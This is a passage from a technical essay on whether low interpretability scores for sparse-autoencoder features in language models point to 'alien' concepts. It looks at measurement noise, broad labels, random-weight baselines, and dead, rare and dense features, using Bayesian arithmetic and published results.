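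That last possibility resembles a problem about languages that Davidson (1974) raised in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. He observed that if we met creatures whose noises we couldn't translate at all, any evidence that we couldn't interpret the noises would equally be evidence that they weren't speech. (He thought this argument too quick, because it just stipulates that a language must be translatable, and he spent the rest of the paper arguing for that conclusion.) Similarly, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that unreadable directions would satisfy a sparse autoencoder's training objective just as well as readable ones. A feature that nobody can describe may therefore be just a direction that was useful for reconstruction.

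The comparison with Davidson is limited. He held that we have no grasp of what makes something a language apart from our ability to translate it, but researchers can test whether a feature matters to the model without knowing what it stands for. Pierucci and colleagues therefore look for three properties in a candidate, and a low score bears only on the third: researchers can find the candidate reliably across contexts, changing it affects the model's computation or behavior, and attempts to say what it means give weak or unstable results.

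For the effect on the model, they propose a Bayes factor,

$$BF_{10} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_0)}$$

where $D$ is the data from interventions on the feature and from matched control conditions. $H_1$ is a statistical model that allows the feature an effect of its own, and $H_0$ is one that puts every change down to context and general disturbance. A value well above 1 favors a real effect. But a feature for apostrophes could pass this test easily, and Pierucci and colleagues agree that a causal role doesn't make a representation alien.

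### The inference in numbers

A different use of Bayes' rule shows how much a low score should change anyone's mind. Let $A$ mean that a feature represents an alien concept, in whichever sense one has chosen, and let $L$ mean that it scores low. Then

$$P(A \mid L) = \frac{P(L \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(L \mid A)\,P(A) + P(L \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)}$$

$P(A)$ is the probability that a feature is alien before anyone looks at its score, and $P(\neg A)$ is the probability that it is not. $P(L \mid A)$ is the share of alien features that score low, and $P(L \mid \neg A)$ is the share of ordinary features that do. "Ordinary" means any feature that is not alien, including one that represents nothing. The result, $P(A \mid L)$, is the probability that a feature is alien given its low score.

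Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 features (1%) are alien and that 95 of those score low. If 40% of the 9,900 ordinary features also score low, that adds 3,960, so 95 of the 4,055 low-scoring features are alien. A low score then raises the probability that a feature is alien from 1% to about 2.3%. If only 5% of ordinary features score low, that adds 495, so 95 of the 590 low-scoring features are alien, and the probability rises to about 16%. A low score is stronger evidence in the second case only because fewer ordinary features score low.

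The denominator of Bayes' rule is simply $P(L)$, the share of all features that score low, and researchers can measure this without knowing which features are alien. Since $P(L \mid A)$ can't exceed 1, it follows that

$$P(A \mid L) \le \frac{P(A)}{P(L)}$$

In the 2023 results, about 99.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored below 0.8. If that counts as low, a low score can multiply the probability of an alien concept by at most 1/0.997, or about 1.003. A probability of 1% would rise to at most 1.003%, even if every neuron representing an alien concept scored low.

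A stricter cut-off raises the maximum amount by which a low score can increase the probability that a feature is alien. If "low" means the bottom 5% of scores, a low score could multiply that probability by up to 20. But this would require alien features to be concentrated in the bottom 5%, and it isn't obvious that they would be. A feature can also score that low because its description fails due to an unrepresentative sample of examples.

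The prior probability matters as much as the scores, and nobody knows what it is. With a prior of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the more favorable case above ends at about 0.2%, not 16%. The cardinality argument doesn't help set the prior, because it counts possible properties, not the ones that trained models use. People who disagree about the prior can still agree on how far a given score should move them, and experiments can improve that estimate.

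### Ruling out ordinary causes

Researchers can improve it by removing features whose low scores have an ordinary explanation. They can retest a feature on more text, discard it if it is dead or dense, check whether it is a mixture of familiar concepts, and try a better explainer. The table continues the illustrative example, starting where 40% of ordinary features score low. It assumes that each of these features scores low for only one reason and that the checks never remove an alien feature.

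| Ordinary cause removed | Ordinary features still unexplained | Probability that a remaining feature is alien |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40% | 2.3% |
| measurement error | 25% | 3.7% |
| dead and dense features | 20% | 4.6% |
| mixtures and combinations | 10% | 8.8% |
| weak explainer | 5% | 16% |
| most of what is left | 1% | 49% |

The early checks remove the most features but barely change the probability that a remaining feature represents an alien concept. Reducing the share of ordinary features that survive from 40% to 20% raises that probability by little more than two percentage points, while reducing it from 5% to 1% raises it by about 33. So a study that rules out one or two major causes of low scores adds little support for the alien interpretation, even if it explains half of the low scores. The case depends on how many ordinary features survive all the checks, and even a few that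 score low for a reason nobody considered can undermine it.

The 16% in the table also depends heavily on the assumption that the checks remove no alien features. An alien feature could be dense, for example, and a researcher who discards every dense feature would discard it too. If the checks removed half of the low-scoring alien features along with the ordinary ones, the 16% would fall to about 9%.

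Which features a check should remove depends on the meaning of "alien". Suppose a page-long description raises a feature's score from 0.1 to 0.9. The check should remove the feature if "alien" means that humans can't grasp the concept, but keep it as a good candidate if "alien" means that the concept is unwieldy, since explaining it well took a page.

### High scores can hide alien concepts

Alien features may score high more often than in the example so far, where nearly all of them score low, because a familiar label can fit most of the test texts while missing the distinction that the model draws. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even high-scoring descriptions might do very poorly on texts unlike those tested, since they only describe a correlation.

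A label that is too broad can still get a perfect score on a detection test. Suppose a feature activates on one text in 1,000, and its label fits those texts and an equal number that don't activate it. The test uses 50 activating texts and 50 random ones that don't activate the feature. Each random text has only about a 0.1% chance of fitting the label, so there is a 95% chance that none of the 50 does. A competent scorer would then classify all 100 texts correctly.

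Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested how well different metrics detect this fault. They took neurons from vision and language models, found the best matching concept for each, and doubled the number of inputs the concept covered by adding random ones. A sound metric should give the inflated concept a lower score. Correlation over uniformly sampled inputs did so for 99.9% of neurons. With top-and-random sampling, the kind used for the 2023 scores, correlation fell for only 60%, and balanced accuracy fell for 54%. Replacing the random additions with real broader categories, such as "animal" for "dog", gave essentially the same results.

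Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature for expectations that are later revised, and it could go undetected in the same way. Few random texts would fit that label without activating the feature, so a standard test might never show that the model's grouping is narrower than the label.

A label can also be wrong without being too broad. Šekrst and Geld discuss natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an internal state in English and another tries to rebuild the state from that description. Anthropic's researchers used this method to check whether a model was aware that it was being tested. They compared test transcripts with real ones, steered the model towards and away from awareness, and made prompts more realistic, and their measure changed as expected each time. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial-looking prompts or the formatting of benchmarks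 would have changed in the same way. Both alternatives are familiar concepts, but an unfamiliar concept that correlated with testing could be given the same label.

All this makes both low and high scores weaker evidence. Suppose half of the alien features get passable familiar labels, so that only 50% of them score low instead of 95%. If 40% of ordinary features still score low, a low score raises the probability of an alien concept from 1% to only about 1.2%, and a high score lowers it to only about 0.8%.

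Even if a test exposed the mismatch, we would still have to interpret it. Davidson imagines a companion who watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl" (both are two-masted boats). The companion may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may use the word differently, and Davidson thought no evidence could force us to choose between a difference in beliefs and a difference in concepts. A feature labelled "yawls" that also activates on some ketches raises the same question, but here we can check what the model writes about the boat. If it writes "yawl", it has probably misidentified the boat. If it correctly writes "ketch", the feature probably groups boats in a way the label doesn't capture.

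## How much of a low score is measurement error?

A good description can get a low score through bad luck with the test texts. Suppose a description leads the scorer to the right answer on 80% of all texts, and the test uses 20 of them. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the true 80%, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} \approx 0.09$$

The number of right answers follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of 12 or fewer out of 20 (a score of 0.6 or less) is about 3.2%. So a researcher who scores 10,000 features with descriptions this good should expect about 320 of them to look badly explained.

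### How many texts researchers use

The number of texts used to test a description varies a lot between pipelines. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, uses 14 per feature: 10 random texts, 2 that activate the feature most strongly, and 2 drawn with a preference for strong activations. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a study of autoencoders for medical text, used 50 test examples per feature, plus random texts that do not activate it. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts, and *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used up to 64 of each. The table shows how these numbers affect the score of a description that is right 80% of the time.

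| Test | Texts per feature | Standard error | Features per 10,000 that score 0.6 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAEBench* | 14 | 0.11 | about 440 |
| the example above | 20 | 0.09 | about 320 |
| *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* | 100 | 0.04 | fewer than 1 |
| *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* | up to 128 | 0.035 | fewer than 1 |

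With 100 texts, this kind of bad luck almost never happens. It is also much rarer for better descriptions. If a description lets the scorer be right 90% of the time, only about 15 features in 10,000 would score 0.6 or less, even on 14 texts.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps of the 14-text test. The scorer lists the texts it expects to activate the feature, and the score is the share of the 14 that it classifies correctly. Ten of the texts are random, so if none of those activates the feature, a scorer that lists nothing gets 10 out of 14, or 0.71. A score of 0.6 is worse than that and takes at least six errors, at least two of them on random texts. Each error on a random text means either that the description fits a text that doesn't activate the feature, or that the feature activates on a text the description misses.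 Even a very weak activation can cause the second kind of error, because a text counts as activating if any token's activation exceeds 1% of the highest activation in the top texts.

Significance tests usually guard against high scores that arise by chance, so they are less helpful for judging whether a low score is measurement error. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines features of a model that predicts protein structures. In each trial, the scorer has to spot the one example in five that does not activate the feature. Each feature gets between 24 and 54 trials and counts as interpretable if the scorer is right at least half the time. A scorer that guessed would be right 20% of the time and, even with only 24 trials, would reach that threshold at most once in a thousand tests. But a feature on which the scorer's true accuracy is 60% would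 miss the threshold in about 11% of 24-trial tests. The threshold suits researchers who want to be sure that their interpretable features are real, but studying the features that miss it requires a test of whether their true accuracy could still be high.

### What happens on a second draw

Retesting low-scoring features would rule out most of the well-described ones that scored low by chance. If 100 features with descriptions no better than guessing were added to the 10,000 well-described ones, about 87 of the 100 would score 0.6 or less on 20 texts. So would 320 of the well-described features, which means almost four in five low-scoring features would have good descriptions. After a second test on 20 fresh texts, about 75 of the badly described features and only 10 of the well-described ones would have scored low both times.

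van der Ben and colleagues measured how well real scores repeat. They scored about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, on several random draws of activating texts, and computed the intraclass correlation:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's score from draw to draw. The ICC would be 1 if each feature's score stayed the same across draws, and around 0 if the differences between features on one draw didn't predict the differences on the next.

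| Score | ICC across draws, Pythia-160M | ICC across draws, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| simulation | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| detection | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.16 |

van der Ben and colleagues call anything below 0.5 poor. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

The ICC gives a rough estimate of how much of a low score is error. If a feature scores below average on one draw, its expected shortfall on the next is the first shortfall multiplied by the ICC. Detection scores on Pythia-160M averaged about 0.67, so a feature that scored 0.40 fell short by 0.27. With an ICC of 0.18, we would expect it to fall short by about 0.05 (0.18 × 0.27) on a new draw and score about 0.62. By this estimate, noise accounts for about 82% of the shortfall on Pythia-160M and about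 93% on Apertus-8B.

Averaging over several draws makes scores more reliable. A standard result, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the reliability of an average over $k$ draws as

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the ICC for one draw. To reach 0.75, which counts as good, detection would need about 14 draws on Pythia-160M and about 40 on Apertus-8B. Simulation might need 80 or more on Pythia-160M, even if its true ICC lies at the top of the confidence interval.

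I wouldn't rely too heavily on the exact percentages, because the ICC depends on the features sampled as well as the test. It is lower when the features are similar to one another than when the sample mixes very clear features with very unclear ones. Still, the texts seem to be the main source of the instability. When the researchers kept the same texts and only reworded the descriptions, detection had an ICC of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.93 on Apertus-8B.

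Averages were far more stable than individual scores. Mean detection scores on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different collections of text, including Wikipedia and program code. We would expect this from random error, which raises some scores and lowers others. Random error can therefore explain why a particular feature is at the bottom of a list, but not why nearly all of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored poorly in 2023.

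### Do low-scoring features look strange?

If many low scores are noise, the features behind them should often look ordinary to anyone who inspects them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, came across some evidence of this while studying sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature activates on new texts that resemble its known activating texts. Their method needs no description:

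1. Search 2 million tokens for texts that activate the feature. Keep 15 short excerpts, 10 with the highest activations and 5 drawn with a preference for strong ones. Each excerpt contains the activating token and the 10 tokens on either side.
2. Show the excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for 10 new texts in the same pattern.
3. Run the subject model on the new texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of them that activate it.

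Leaving out the description removes an ambiguity, because when a feature doesn't activate on a text written from a description, the cause could be either the description or the feature. When the researchers added automatic descriptions to the prompt, the new texts activated the features less often. They think this happened because the descriptions were sometimes too general or imprecise. If so, the excerpts contained information about the features that the descriptions missed.

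They sampled 10,000 features from an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Only 2,061 passed both filters, which required the search to find at least 15 activating texts and at least 90% of the shortened excerpts to still activate the feature. Most of these features had high sensitivity, and most also scored well on the 14-text test, with 1,347 scoring at least 0.9.

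Sensitivity and explanation score had a correlation of only 0.24. Noise probably accounts for part of the gap between this figure and a strong correlation, since one measure uses 14 texts and the other 10. If each had a reliability of 0.5, for example, a true correlation of 0.48 would appear as 0.24. But some of the disagreement is real. Of the 1,347 high-scoring features, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. (One known cause is that a narrower feature activates in place of a broader one.)

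A human check tested whether poor generated texts caused the low sensitivity. Annotators, who included at least one of the researchers, saw several activating excerpts and one further text, and rated how closely it resembled them without knowing where it came from. Of the 102 texts, 24 activated the feature, 16 came from unrelated features, and 62 were generated texts that had failed to activate it. The annotators rated 79% of the texts that failed as indistinguishable from the excerpts, compared with 83% of those that activated the feature. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated. So the low sensitivity seems to come from the features themselves.

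However, that check used only features with scores of at least 0.9, so it doesn't show whether low-scoring features make sense. The researchers looked at features with high sensitivity and low scores, and because these appeared interpretable to them, they concluded that the low scores mainly reflected noise. The appendix shows eight such features, drawn at random from those with a sensitivity of at least 0.8 and a score of at most 0.6.

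This group is a good place to look for alien concepts. A language model could continue the pattern from examples but could not recognise it from the description, which is how a concept might behave if models share it but have no words for it. Finding ordinary features there counts against the alien interpretation.

This inspection is weak evidence, though. It had no blinding or control group, and the appendix shows only four activating excerpts and four generated ones for each feature, few enough that a reader could see a pattern by chance. The sample also had only eight features. Even if all eight were clearly interpretable, up to 31% of the whole group might not be, at 95% confidence.

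The filters also limit the result, because they removed almost four-fifths of the features. The first removed rare features, and the second removed features that depend on more context than a short excerpt contains. Pierucci and colleagues' imagined "syntactic braid", which tracks clause depth and text length, would probably have failed the second. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they may have favored simpler features. The excerpt filter also removed a larger share of features from larger dictionaries, excluding 51% in autoencoders with about 65,000 entries and 79% in those with a million. The result therefore applies mainly to fairly common features that depend on nearby words, which are not the features most likely to be alien.

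### Errors that raise scores

Other errors are systematic, so using more random texts of the same kind would not average them out. The best-documented one raises scores, but it still matters for interpreting low scores because it makes high-scoring units look better understood than they are.

This error comes from descriptions that are too broad, such as "the word *stop*" for the feature that activates on "stop" only after words like "don't". In OpenAI's 2023 test, which used five top-activating texts and five random ones, that description goes wrong only if a random text contains "stop" in some other phrase. If a share $q$ of texts does, the chance that the test includes at least one is

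$$1 - (1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

If the two descriptions give different answers on one text in 200, about 2.5% of tests will include such a text. In the other 97.5%, the broad description scores as well as the exact one. On texts that all contain "stop", half of them without a negation, the broad description would be wrong about half the time. Adding more random texts would help only slowly, because so few of them distinguish the two descriptions.

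In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues, who used a similar example about years, checked how often OpenAI's highest-scoring descriptions had faults of this kind. They randomly chose 300 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences, then recorded whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for words that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fit the description. In a manual check, more than 95% of the test sentences were valid.

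The neurons activated on 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons (recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to days of the week, but the neuron did not activate on "Thursday" and did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 neurons, higher scores on OpenAI's test did not go with better audit results (the correlation was −0.1), but all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

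The audit also tested whether the neurons do what their descriptions suggest. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on two versions of a prompt and copied neuron values from one run into the other. For example, if some neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The tests covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. For most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's explanations changed the answers about as much as choosing them at random. Numbers were the exception, but even there, choosing neurons by how closely their activity followed the relevant words worked far better.

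Sparse autoencoders show a weaker version of this gap. Wang and colleagues trained 90 of them and found a rank correlation of about 0.3 between each one's average explanation score and how well its features could steer a model's output.

So the high-scoring neurons are a poor benchmark for the low-scoring ones. If the best descriptions miss half of what activates a neuron, incomplete descriptions are the normal result of OpenAI's method, and we need no special explanation when a low-scoring neuron gets one. The audit did not include low-scoring neurons, so we can't tell from it how much worse their descriptions would have done.

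Vague wording can introduce errors too, which can lower or raise a score. Huang and colleagues found "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions. If a neuron's description is "mentions of pizza and related food items", the scorer has to decide whether that includes pasta. Fuzzing seems especially sensitive to wording. When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, fuzzing scores had an ICC of only 0.24 on Pythia-160M and 0.27 on Apertus-8B.

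### Scores for models with random weights

Heap and colleagues gave the scores a more basic test by applying them to language models that had learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia models:

| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| trained | nothing |
| initial | they used the model as it was before any training |
| randomised | they replaced all weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance |
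| randomised, embeddings kept | the same, except that each token kept its trained input vector |
| control | they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared |

In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions did worse in the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer models found a clear difference between trained and random weights. But the similarity in scores held across several autoencoder settings and, in a subset of the models, when the autoencoders had ten times more training data.

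The comparison with the control suggests a reason. In the randomised versions, each token always enters the network as the same vector, and random layers leave enough of that vector intact for an autoencoder to find it. In the control, the weights are trained but the vectors carry no information about the tokens. In one untrained model, for example, a feature activates on the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. The feature is easy to describe even though the model has no concept of coaches, simulators or shoes.

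A good score shows that a unit's activity follows a pattern in the text that the scorer can recognise, but not that the model learned the pattern. Some features of random models also score badly, and these can't be alien concepts because random models have learned no concepts.

If training created many alien concepts and these scored low, trained models should have more low-scoring features than random models. The overlap in the 6.9-billion-parameter model gives no sign of a large excess, but the experiment could not have detected a small one, such as 1%. Heap and colleagues scored 100 features per autoencoder. If about 40% of them scored low in both models, the difference would have to reach roughly 14 percentage points to stand out from sampling error.

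Similar averages can also hide different kinds of features. A trained model might have some abstract features that are harder to describe and others that are easier, and their scores could cancel out in the average.

Randomising part of the autoencoder, instead of the model, also has a surprisingly small effect on standard measures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), freezing one half of the autoencoder at random values only modestly reduced how well its reconstructions preserved the model's predictions. A version that allowed small adjustments to the frozen directions performed nearly as well as a fully trained autoencoder, and sometimes better. These results concern reconstruction rather than explanation scores, but they make it more plausible that some features in an ordinary autoencoder are fairly arbitrary directions that don't correspond to any concept a description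 could miss.

### Do the scores favor single-token features?

To compare the kinds of features that the models had, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. They took a feature's top-activating texts, added up its activation on each distinct token, and computed the entropy of the result:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the total activation that falls on token $t$. The entropy is 0 bits if all of the activation falls on "trainers" and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight tokens.

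Entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones in trained models. It was generally lower in the random versions and did not rise with depth, so their features stayed close to single words. The control had high entropy throughout. The average fuzzing score did not reflect this difference between trained and random models.

The paper's appendix plots entropy against fuzzing score for individual features of the largest model. In the random versions, features with higher entropy tended to score lower. This tendency was weaker in the trained model, which also had features with both high entropy and high scores. So single-token features tend to score higher, but an abstract feature can still score well.

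The tendency in the random versions may reflect accurate scoring. A random network hasn't been trained to group tokens by meaning, so a feature that responds to many of them is probably a jumble, and a low score is correct. In a trained model, a feature with the same low score could be a jumble, or it could represent either a familiar abstraction that the explainer missed or something unfamiliar.

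A feature from layer 12 of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model illustrates the difficulty. The three texts that activate it most strongly are a remark about running a program in a version of Java, an introduction to three-dimensional coordinates, and a line of Python code. The explainer's description is a catch-all about punctuation and "grammatical elements". All three texts are technical, but it is hard to see what else they have in common, and the texts alone aren't enough to tell whether they share anything more.

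Entropy is also a crude measure of abstraction, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. A feature for words ending in "-ing" would have high entropy, although the rule is simple. The feature for "don't stop" would have an entropy of 0 because it activates only on "stop", even though its activation depends on the previous word.

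## Why are dead, rare and dense features hard to explain?

How often a feature activates also affects how well anyone can describe it. An explainer works from examples of text that activate the feature. A dead feature never activates on the texts examined, so it provides no examples, and a rare feature provides few. Dense features, which activate on a large share of all tokens (commonly more than 10%), provide many examples, but these often seem to have nothing in common.

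### How features die

Dead features are mostly a side effect of how autoencoders learn. In the type described earlier, feature $i$ activates only when $\mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i$ is above zero. If this sum is below zero for every internal state in the training data, the activation is always zero, and a small enough change to $\mathbf{f}_i$ or $b_i$ leaves it at zero. Training makes small changes that reduce the error, but no small change to this feature affects the error, so the feature stays dead.

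In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), a standard encoder left 54–69% of features dead in three layers of Gemma 2 2B. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective that makes dead features reconstruct whatever the live features missed. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), adding this loss to an autoencoder with 9,216 features cut the share of dead features from 29% to 0.4%. Without the loss, allowing 256 features to be active at once instead of 64 cut it to 4%. The number of dead features therefore depends heavily on choices unrelated to what the language model represents.

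It also depends on the texts. Paulo and colleagues ran an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, a larger model in the same family, and counted the features that never activated:

| Texts | Tokens per excerpt | Features that never activated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens of RedPajama | 256 | 15% |
| RedPajama | 1,024 | 5% |
| the Pile | 256 | 1% |

RedPajama and the Pile are both large text collections, but the Pile is closer to what the autoencoder was trained on. About 20,000 features looked dead on RedPajama and only about 1,300 on the Pile, so at least 18,000 of the features that looked dead on RedPajama activated on the Pile. Many also activated when the excerpts were longer, perhaps because some features activate only far into a document.

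Even a very long search can miss a live feature. If a feature activates independently on a share $p$ of tokens, the chance of seeing no activations in $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A search of 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of finding no activations of a feature that activates once in 10 million tokens. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, many features counted as dead still activated, but too rarely for the test to detect.

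### Left out or counted as failures

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) excluded dead features when they assessed interpretability in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. Two of the researchers inspected 30 random features from each autoencoder, ignoring any that had not activated in 100,000 inputs, and often found more than 80% of the rest interpretable. Counting dead features as failures can lower such a figure a lot. If 80% of live features are interpretable, the figure for the whole dictionary is 68% when 15% of all features are dead, and 32% when 60% are dead.

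Counting dead features as failures makes sense when judging an autoencoder, since they waste space in the dictionary. It is less useful for judging whether a model has alien concepts, because a feature that never activates gives no evidence that it represents anything. Dead features also have no simulation score, so they can't explain published low scores unless someone records a missing score as zero.

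But leaving them out means that a feature for something that comes up only in a few unusual documents may never get a score. Such a feature may even be lost during training. For most of their autoencoders, Kissane and colleagues periodically reset features that activated extremely rarely, so that the autoencoder could use them for something else.

### Where rare features come from

Larger dictionaries contain more rare features. In the autoencoder with 131,000 features, 30% activated at most 200 times on the 10 million tokens of RedPajama. In an autoencoder with 16,000 features for the same model, around 10% did.

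Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows why the training objective pushes in this direction. Suppose an autoencoder rebuilds a state as $c_1\mathbf{f}_1 + c_2\mathbf{f}_2$, where both directions have length 1. The sparsity penalty charges it for $c_1 + c_2$. A single feature pointing straight at the same state would need an activation of only

$$\|c_1\mathbf{f}_1 + c_2\mathbf{f}_2\| \le c_1 + c_2$$

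If a state has activations of 3 and 4 on two directions at right angles, the sparsity penalty is their sum, 7. A single feature dedicated to that combination would reduce the penalty to 5. So a dictionary with enough room can lower the penalty by adding a feature for each particular combination, and in the limit one for every data point. A feature that covers only a handful of states is rare because of how the dictionary is built, whatever the model does with those states.

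Some rare features are failures of training. Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, found that about 60% of his autoencoder's features activated on fewer than one token in 10,000. The ones he looked at made no sense, and they barely affected how well the autoencoder worked. Nearly all of them also pointed in almost the same direction, so they probably don't each represent a separate unusual concept. Anthropic's autoencoder had far fewer such features, and Nanda suspected that his had more because he used a simpler method to reset rare features.

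More recent results also suggest that many rare features are unimportant. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, presented in 2026, compares autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point. The features that changed from run to run contributed little to the model's predictions, and most were rare features that respond to the surface form of the text.

Rarity alone does not necessarily make a feature hard to explain. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), a feature's activation frequency did not correlate with its detection score. A feature for a raised half of the diaphragm activated on only 159 of 500,000 samples but scored 0.97. Its concept is specific and has a standard name, and 159 examples are enough to write a description and test it. A feature with five examples would be much harder to score reliably,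 even if its concept were just as simple.

### Are dense features a training fault?

Dense features are few, but they account for a good part of the autoencoder's activity because they activate so often. A feature that activates on 20% of tokens activates as often as 2,000 features combined that each activate on one token in 10,000. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore argued that averaging scores over randomly chosen features can be misleading, because it hides a small number of frequently active features that nobody can interpret.

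Dense features also cause problems for the detection test, which needs texts that do not activate the feature. If a feature activated independently on 20% of tokens, 99.9% of 32-token texts would contain at least one activation. Real activations cluster, so the true share is lower, but the texts without any activations may be unusual.

Many researchers suspected that dense features were a fault of the autoencoder. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this by retraining:

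1. They trained an autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's final layer, and collected the directions of its dense features.
2. They removed from every internal state whatever lay along those directions. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions, the new state is $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - UU^{\top}\mathbf{x}$.
3. They trained a new autoencoder on the altered states.
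4. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of features that were not dense.

The new autoencoder learned almost no dense features, while the comparison autoencoder still learned many. Doubling the dictionary to 32,768 features gave the same result. If the training procedure produced dense features regardless of the data, they should have reappeared in the remaining directions. Longer training didn't remove the dense features.

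This is good evidence that dense features come from something in the model's internal states, but it doesn't show that each one corresponds to something the model uses. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, found that autoencoders with different random starts learned the same dense subspace (the space that the dense directions span) but different individual features within it. Those features may be arbitrary axes for the subspace, like grids drawn at different angles over a map of the same town. Inputs that score high on one axis may then have nothing else in common, and some dense features could be hard to describe for this reason alone.

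In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith (2025) tried to remove dense features by penalising features that activate too often. A commenter objected that if these features span a dense subspace, splitting them into rarer ones could improve interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from what the model represents.

### Pairs that point in opposite directions

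Most very dense features come in pairs. The autoencoders here have two directions for each feature: an encoder direction, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Sun and colleagues gave each feature $i$ the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\Big(\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)\cdot\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{e}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are the encoder and decoder directions. A cosine of −1 means that two directions are exactly opposite, so a perfect pair scores (−1) × (−1) = 1. Two identical features would also score 1, but the researchers found none. Most features that activate on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

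The pairing seems to come from the autoencoder. Its activations can't be negative, so it needs two features to represent a quantity that can lie on either side of a middle value. Dorrell worked this out for data that vary along a single line. When the penalty is small, the best autoencoder uses one feature if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, and two opposite features otherwise. He reports that the pairs disappear in autoencoders that allow negative activations. An explainer that describes each feature separately therefore has only half of the quantity to work from at a time.

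However, features that point in opposite directions don't always have opposite meanings. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines 30 pairs of nearly opposite features from another type of autoencoder, without selecting for density. The judges rated 63% of the pairs as unrelated in meaning, about the same as for random pairs, and steering with the two features did not act like moving in opposite directions along one axis. So researchers need evidence beyond the features' directions to establish what a dense pair does.

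### Six kinds of dense feature

Sun and colleagues looked for this evidence in publicly released autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, each with about 16,000 features. They sorted dense features into six kinds and set a cut-off for each:

| What the feature tracks | Measure | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| position in the text | rank correlation with the distance from the last period, the last line break or the start of the text | stronger than 0.4, positive or negative |
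| the topic now active in a passage | share of changed verdicts that match the direction of steering | above 0.75 |
| output uncertainty | share of the encoder direction that lies in the 10 directions with the least effect on token scores | above 0.2 |
| first letter of the next word | share of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens that start with the same character | at least 0.9 |
| part of speech | how well "is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb" predicts activation (AUC) | above 0.75 |
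| main axis of variation | cosine similarity with that axis | above 0.75 |

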